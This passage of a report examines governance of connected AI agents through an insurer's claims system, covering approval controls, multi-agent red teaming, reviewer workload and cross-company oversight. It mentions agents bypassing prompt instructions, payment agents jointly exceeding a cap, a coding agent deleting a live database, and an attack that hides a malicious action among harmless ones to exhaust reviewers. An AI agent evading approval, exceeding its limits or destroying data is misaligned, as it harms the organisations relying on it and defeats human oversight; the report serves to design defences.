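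The agencies agree more closely on how approval should work. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. IMDA prefers to enforce approval in the software, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. An employee who approves all 160 payments in ten minutes, for example, is not meaningfully reviewing them.

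### Testing the agents together

The agencies recommend "multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing", in which testers attack or disrupt a group of agents. They also advise repeating evaluations with and without other agents present. For the insurer, this could mean testing the assessment agent alone, then with the intake agent, and comparing its decisions. The agencies consider analysing components separately insufficient, and recommend STPA, the method that starts from possible losses, and a related method for investigating incidents. They do not specify a number of test runs or an acceptable failure rate.

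IMDA says agents should be tested together because their interactions can produce behaviour that nobody could predict from testing each one alone. Its framework asks organisations to test agents before deployment for overall task accuracy, policy compliance and tool use. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. In the claims system, the map would start at the policyholder's attachment and show every agent and tool its contents could reach.

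The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that the providers set in advance. A provider could choose, for example, "no unapproved payment in 299 varied claims", but it could also set a separate threshold for each agent and never test the handoffs.

### Responsibility inside and between organisations

IMDA holds organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, accountable for what the agents do. Its example of how to divide the work is a three-agent system that drafts reports at PwC Singapore. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft. The technical team is responsible for the whole application, including the handoffs. If the insurer instead gave each of its four agents to a different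 department, it would need to make someone responsible for the messages between the agents.

IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. An organisation should also request technical features such as an identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the supplier cannot provide them, the organisation should consider another product or restrict what the agent may do. In another of the case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD goes further. By default, it confines agents embedded in a vendor's software to that vendor's own products, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested.

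The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools and components. This requirement applies less clearly to a repair firm's agent that sends an insurer a quote, because the repair firm supplies no part of the insurer's system and neither company controls the other's agent.

Reid and colleagues propose a shared framework for such cases and compare it to the one that lets aircraft fly routinely from Sydney to Singapore under two national regulators. The participating organisations would agree on disclosure, testing, technical standards and a way to settle disputes. They would also share infrastructure, such as an identity system and monitoring across all their agents. The Australian government commissioned the report containing this proposal, but no organisation is obliged to take part.

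### General duties or specific rules

A general duty still applies when the technology changes. Agent2Agent did not exist when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so a rule that named the protocols of the day would not have covered it. Singapore has revised its framework twice within five months, which is far easier to do with voluntary guidance than with a law. Speeki's *Multi-agent systems*, a company blog, similarly argues that rules should require that people can review the messages between agents, whichever protocol carries them, rather than mandate particular protocols.

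General wording also lets guidance cover more uses. Dayos's password resets and Bank of Singapore's memos both need oversight, but a rule strict enough for a bank's customer files would make the password agent pointless.

The argument for specific rules is that an organisation can meet a general duty for each agent separately without checking the agents' combined effect. The three copies of the payment agent paid a total of €27,000 against a daily cap of €25,000. Each copy could have had a log, a limit and a supervisor, and the insurer might have met every general duty on records, permissions and oversight. Those duties would not have required anyone to add up the three payments, but a rule that shared limits need a shared counter would have.

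Specific rules are also easier to audit. An auditor can quickly check whether a delegation has an expiry time, but may argue for weeks about whether its scope was "appropriate". Specific rules matter even more when tasks pass between companies. If the insurer takes "adequate records" to mean an entry for every handoff and the repair firm takes it to mean a daily total, nobody can trace a payment across both sets of records.

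But a specific rule can require the wrong thing. The agencies ask for mutual transport layer security on every call between agents, which means that the two programs prove their identities to each other as they connect. If a gateway between two agents substitutes its own identity, the insurer could follow the rule and still not know which agent sent a request. The agencies partly address this by also asking for fresh proof of an agent's identity before every privileged call.

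A rule can avoid both problems if it specifies the result and leaves the technique open. For example, it could require organisations to show, for every payment, which agent sent it, who approved it and on whose authority. An auditor could check this by picking twenty payments, and the rule would still make sense if the protocol changed. The agencies' "recorded grant chains" come close to such a rule.

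Smaller organisations would still need technical standards that specify which technique is good enough. The EU already takes this approach, in which the AI Act sets the duties and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. The standards for high-risk systems were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the corresponding duties.

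## Where guidance and technical practice do not meet

An insurer could meet a general duty of human oversight by having one employee approve a long list of payments. To find out whether this protects anyone, an assessor has to identify the control in the claims system that implements the requirement, then find evidence that it works. If the assessor cannot do this, what is missing may be a technical method, a standard shared by several organisations, a measure of success, adoption of an existing method, or someone with the power to act.

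### Five requirements in the claims system

Another organisation can reuse this table by replacing the controls and tests with its own. It should treat a requirement as unmet if nobody has run the test for it.

| Requirement | Control | Test of the control | Main missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | A program before the bank rejects any payment without a matching signed approval | Payments with no approval, a changed amount or a changed account all fail | Adoption |
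| Keep records | One trace links every handoff to an agent copy and its principal | An auditor picks twenty payments and finds out who approved each one | Adoption, plus a shared standard once other companies take part |
| Ensure human oversight | Employees decide on large and unusual payments | Employees catch planted errors at their normal workload | A measure of success |
| Test before use | All four agents process claims together, some with planted faults | No unapproved payment in 299 varied claims, and as many claims completed as by staff | A technical method for rare and slowly developing failures |
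| Assign responsibility | A named employee can stop all payments | An unannounced drill measures the time from the alert to the last payment | Someone with power to act |

Guidance and practice come closest on permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker and Khan's gate both stopped the violations in their tests. The builders ran these tests themselves, but the software is simple enough for others to write and test, and an insurer can check it by sending it payments it should reject. Most systems lack it because the common kits for building agents leave it to the developer.

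There is a similar gap in record-keeping within one company. According to Reid and colleagues, the agent standard AIUC-1 already requires logging the full chain of agents' actions. Tallam built the core of a system that records each decision as evidence for auditors. This core reconstructed the evidence in every trial, but nobody has yet tested the full system with live agents.

In testing before use, 299 clean runs can rule out a failure rate of 1% but provide little evidence about a disclosure that happens once in 10,000 claims. Assigning responsibility requires no new technology. An employee who is named in the plan but needs a committee's permission to stop payments would fail the drill.

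### What reviews of organisations have found

In its *Letter to Industry on Artificial Intelligence*, Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), reported its findings from late 2025 on selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees. All were adopting AI, and many organisations in these industries were trying or introducing it for work such as claims triage. Most recognised that existing risk rules apply to AI, but few had put this into practice.

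Several of the weaknesses match rows of the table. Systems for managing identities and access had not adapted to AI agents. Many organisations relied on written policies or later checks to keep staff from using unapproved AI tools, and had no software to block the tools. They also tended to examine samples at a single point in time, and few monitored their systems continuously. If the claims system passed such a check in January and the supplier changed the intake agent's model in March, the insurer might not notice a rise in errors until the following January.

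APRA's letter gives no counts and covers AI in general, so it does not show how many organisations have these problems with connected agents. It is still good evidence of an adoption gap, because a regulator examined the organisations, which were among the largest in their industries.

Patil cites a survey of 285 IT and security professionals with similar results. Only 23% had a formal strategy for agent identities, and 18% were confident that their access systems could manage them. 84% said they could not pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour. These figures are self-reported, and an actual audit might find more or fewer failures.

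### Turning a rule into a check

Part of the gap arises because official requirements are written for people. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to decide which requirements software should enforce while an agent runs. A requirement qualifies if software can observe the relevant facts, if those facts are enough to determine whether the agent has broken it, and if a later check would come too late. Other requirements should be handled through system design, human review or audits.

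For the claims system, this could give the following division:

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment without a matching approval | Check before each payment | Software can compare the two, and the bank may not return the money |
| The intake agent has no access to health records | System design | The insurer can leave out the connection altogether |
| The repair price is reasonable | Human reviewer | The answer requires judgement |
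| Staff review every agent's permissions twice a year | Audit | Nothing depends on an immediate answer |

Koch demonstrates the method on a purchasing agent. The case study shows how to place the controls, but it doesn't measure how many failures they prevent.

Patil goes a step further and translates 20 controls from a US government security catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, into constraints that software attaches to each delegation. These constraints follow the opposite rule to permissions. Permissions can only shrink along a chain, while obligations can only accumulate. If *R(0)* is the set of rules that applies to the original task and *B* is the set that a second organisation adds, the task has to satisfy

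*R* = *R(0)* ∪ *B*

where ∪ means that the new set contains every rule from both. If the insurer requires a signed approval and a bank requires a check of the payee's name, a payment that passes from one to the other needs both.

A program searched about 2.7 million states of a model of the design and found no violations of the six properties that do not depend on interpreting language. Patil points out that these guarantees hold only if the software implements the design correctly. A badly translated rule would pass the same search, because the system would enforce it exactly as written.

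Software can also do more than allow or refuse an action. Tallam lists six other responses: pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back. When a claim exceeds an agent's limit, the insurer's software could defer the payment and send the claim to an employee, so that a valid claim is not refused outright.

Rules about sequences of actions are harder, apart from simple ones such as a shared counter for daily payments. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes policies that take an agent's whole path into account, but presents no implementation or experiments.

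### Three levels of shared governance

All the controls in the table depend on the insurer being able to change every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation can change, test or stop every agent, as the insurer can with its own four.

In *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules. They may write the rules together, or one party, such as a marketplace operator, may set them.

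In *open environments*, no common authority exists. The agents may follow voluntary standards, but nobody can make them do so.

The levels depend on where an organisation chooses to use its agents, and greater capability alone doesn't move an agent to a higher level. One system can contain connections at all three levels, so the insurer has to assess each connection separately.

Suppose the insurer stops running its own payment agent and sends approved claims to an agent at an outside bank. The bank chooses that agent's model, instructions and limits, so the insurer loses control over much of what happens to the payment, even though the amount is still €4,200.

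| Control | Insurer runs the payment agent | Bank runs the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The insurer sets and withdraws them | The insurer controls only which instructions it sends |
| Records | One trace covers all four agents | The insurer's trace ends when the instruction leaves |
| Stopping | The insurer shuts the agent down | The insurer asks the bank to stop it |
| Testing | All four agents run together | The insurer needs the bank's help or has to imitate its agent |
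| Model changes | The insurer retests the system first | The insurer may not know about the change |
| Recovery | Staff can cancel during the one-day hold | Staff can cancel only if the bank offers a hold |

The insurer can keep some protection by moving its checks to its own side of the connection. It can compare the instruction with the approval, add the amount to the daily total and hold the instruction for a day before sending it. These checks work as before, but they can't catch an error that the bank's agent makes afterwards.

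The insurer would have to rely on a contract that gives it the right to audit the bank's records, requires notice of model changes and incidents, and limits the use of its own data. APRA found little evidence that contracts with AI suppliers specifically covered these points. It also found that some organisations depended heavily on one provider and that few had tested how they would replace a critical one.

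For shared environments, Reid and colleagues further recommend that both agents state the terms of a transaction in a fixed format before it becomes binding, and that a waiting period follow in which either organisation can intervene. They also recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. If a bank signs a payment record, for example, the signature shows that the bank stands by the record, but not that the payment took place.

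Timing matters more between organisations because one cannot reverse the other's actions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Staff could cancel the order if it were internal to the company, but here the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

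If the insurer instead used an unknown payment agent from a public directory, it would have no contract to enforce and might not know who owned the agent. Technical standards exist for proving an agent's identity, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of such proofs in open environments. They compare the missing institution to Let's Encrypt, the free service that made certificates for secure websites nearly universal. Until something similar exists for agents, the insurer should refuse to send money through an agent it cannot identify.

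Some shared systems already work. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase recognise that an AI agent made it. This solves a narrow problem, since they still can't tell whether the purchase was what the cardholder wanted. But it shows that competing companies can adopt a common method when a payment network provides one.

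### How much people can review

Suppose that after a storm the insurer's agents request approval for every payment, every message to a repair firm and every change to a policyholder's file. Together they make 600 requests an hour. If each takes two minutes to review, the insurer needs

600 × 2 / 60 = 20 reviewers

all working without a break. If reviewers spend 45 minutes of each hour on requests, the number rises to 27.

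With only 15 reviewers working without a break, the insurer could process 450 requests an hour, and 1,200 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. To keep up with the queue, the reviewers would have to cut their average time per request from 120 seconds to 90. With no delay, the insurer might conclude that the process was working, even though requests were getting less attention. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the software should slow the agents down or pause the less important ones until more reviewers are available.

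Asking for fewer approvals can improve safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When that number is 25, reliability falls by two percentage points per additional request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests in total. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult to judge.

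| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the simulation, and Turan assumed the decline in reviewers' reliability, so it cannot show how quickly real reviewers tire. Many dangerous actions got through even at the best setting, because the software that chose which actions to review was often wrong. The result supports limiting reviewers' workload but gives no reason to apply a figure such as 64% to insurance claims.

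Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the software sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

#### Choosing what to review

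Reid and colleagues suggest letting software handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and referring an action to a person if it is unusual, irreversible, high-impact or directed at outsiders, or if the agent has low confidence about it. Low confidence is a weaker criterion than the others because, in experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, agents' confidence estimates barely distinguished their successes from their failures.

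Suppose 30 of the 600 requests each hour meet the insurer's criteria. The insurer also picks 10 of the other 570 at random. If reviewers spend six minutes on each, they need

40 × 6 / 60 = 4 reviewers

and every reviewed request gets three times as much attention as before.

The random sample tests the criteria but misses almost all errors. If 1% of the 570 routine requests each hour contain an error, that is about six errors, and the sample includes one only about every ten hours. The insurer can accept this for file changes that staff can undo. For payments to new bank accounts, it should review every request or have software compare the account with the policy.

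People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model classify the same 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. Human reviewers might agree more or less often than these roles did, but the insurer has to write down its criteria before it can measure whether staff apply them correctly.

#### Planted errors

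The insurer can test its reviewers by adding claims with known errors to their normal work. Suppose staff catch 70 of 100 planted errors at their usual pace, while other staff with the same training catch 95 when they review the same claims with as much time as they want. The 25-percentage-point difference is an estimate of how much the workload reduces error detection. The five errors missed even with unlimited time may need a different control.

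The insurer also has to count how many correct claims reviewers reject. Software must block the planted payments even when a reviewer approves them. If errors are normally rare, planting too many could make reviewers more alert than usual. With 40 reviews an hour and one planted error in every 100 claims, the insurer would get about three results a day and need about six weeks to collect 100 results.

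Reid and colleagues note that such tests cover only known types of failure. Reviewers who do well on planted invoices could still miss a new kind of fraud. They recommend also using past cases for which people have had enough time to establish the correct answer.

Indirect measures, such as how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agents, can give earlier warning. But a low rate of overruling could mean either that the agents are good or that nobody is reading the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often, which a count of approvals alone would have missed.

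*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers effective. Staff can rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also should not review work they benefit from. At the insurer, this would exclude a manager whose bonus depends on fast payments. The insurer can plant errors to test whether any of these measures helps its own staff catch them.

Software for pausing an agent already exists. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand control back so the person can change the details first. For the claims system, the second option is more useful when an invoice has the wrong amount, because an employee can correct €4,700 to €4,200 without sending the whole claim back. But the insurer still lacks an accepted standard for how many errors its reviewers have to catch.

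### Approving a system before its activities are known

Assessors often have to list all of a system's activities before they approve it, which nobody can do for an agent with a broad task. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps can use them in

20^10 ≈ 10 trillion

different sequences, even before counting the different data it might receive. Reid and colleagues discuss three ways around this problem.

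Organisations usually narrow the system's scope. If the payment agent can only pay an approved claim or send it to an employee, the assessor can examine both outcomes. Reid and colleagues give the example of Allianz's Nemo, which resolves simple insurance claims within fixed procedures. However, such an agent cannot handle cases its designers did not foresee, and the insurer still has to check what its narrow agents can do together.

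Another option is for an employee to approve individual plans. For an unusual claim, the assessment agent might propose requesting a surveyor's report, obtaining two quotes and then recommending an amount. Once the employee approved the plan, software would stop the agent if it tried anything else. If the surveyor found asbestos, the agent would need approval for a new plan.

Tallam's design includes such a check before an agent carries out any step of a plan. It would suit work that people can describe in advance but not reduce to a fixed procedure. But it adds to reviewers' work. With 160 claims a day and five minutes for each plan, the insurer would need 800 minutes of review a day, or almost two full-time employees. If only one claim in ten needed its own plan, review would take 80 minutes.

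The insurer could also grant autonomy gradually, starting the assessment agent on claims of up to €500 and raising the limit after a period of good results. This produces evidence from real work, but success with small claims does not show how the agent will handle large ones, which may involve more documents and more fraud. Each new model version restarts the count. If the supplier changes the model every three months and the insurer sees only 20 large claims in that time, even a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. The insurer therefore needs rules for lowering the limit as well as raising it.

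A combination of measures makes the most sense for the claims system. Payments should stay within a narrow scope because they are hard to reverse. Employees can approve plans for unusual claims, and the limit for ordinary claims can rise as evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues present plan approval and gradual autonomy as possibilities for general-purpose agents, but give no evidence that either has solved the problem. An assessor would still have to decide how much evidence justifies each increase, and there is no accepted standard for that decision.

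### Failures that organisations do not share

When an insurer's agent hands payments to a bank's agent, neither company can test the whole process alone. Suppose the insurer's agent sends "cancel" to stop a payment to a policyholder, but the bank's agent treats this as an instruction to close the request and leave the scheduled payment in place. Each agent could pass its own company's tests, and the policyholder would still receive the money.

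The two companies could find this error in an afternoon by sending a few cancelled payments through a shared test system. Without the bank's cooperation, the insurer can build an imitation of the bank's agent, but the insurer would probably give "cancel" its own meaning there and miss the error. Reid and colleagues consider such imitations less valid than joint tests because the results depend on what the tester assumes about the other agent.

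For two companies with a contract, the main obstacle is getting both to take part in testing. They have to agree who pays for the test system, what they may learn about each other's software and when a change requires a new test. A market with dozens of companies poses a harder technical problem, because agents may adapt to one another over many rounds and new ones may join after the test. Several projects are developing shared test environments, according to Reid and colleagues, who still regard the methods as an open problem.

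Information about real failures is also scarce. Public reporting mostly covers dramatic cases, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. A company that catches a wrong payment before it leaves the bank has little reason to publish the failure and may fear that doing so would hurt its reputation.

Sharing would matter most for rare failures. Suppose ten insurers use similar agents, each handles 3,000 claims, and a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 claims. The chance that a given insurer sees it at least once is

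1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%

Together, the ten insurers handle 30,000 claims and have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If they shared their reports, the insurers that had not seen it could look for the same weakness before it cost them money. The benefit would be smaller if their systems differed, and a shared report would have to describe the agents well enough for other insurers to judge whether it applied to their own systems.

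Such a report could state which handoff failed, which model versions were involved, what detected the error and whether any money left the account, without naming the policyholder. The insurers would also need to use the same terms, or they might record the same error differently, one as a "communication failure" and another as a "wrong payment".

Companies have shared sensitive evidence before. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the international payment messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Reid and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that organisations are willing to cooperate. But it concerned fraud, so it does not show that companies would report their own agents' mistakes, which could embarrass them or expose them to claims. Swift also already connected the banks and could organise the exchange, whereas the ten insurers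 would need an industry association or a regulator to do this and to decide who may see the reports.
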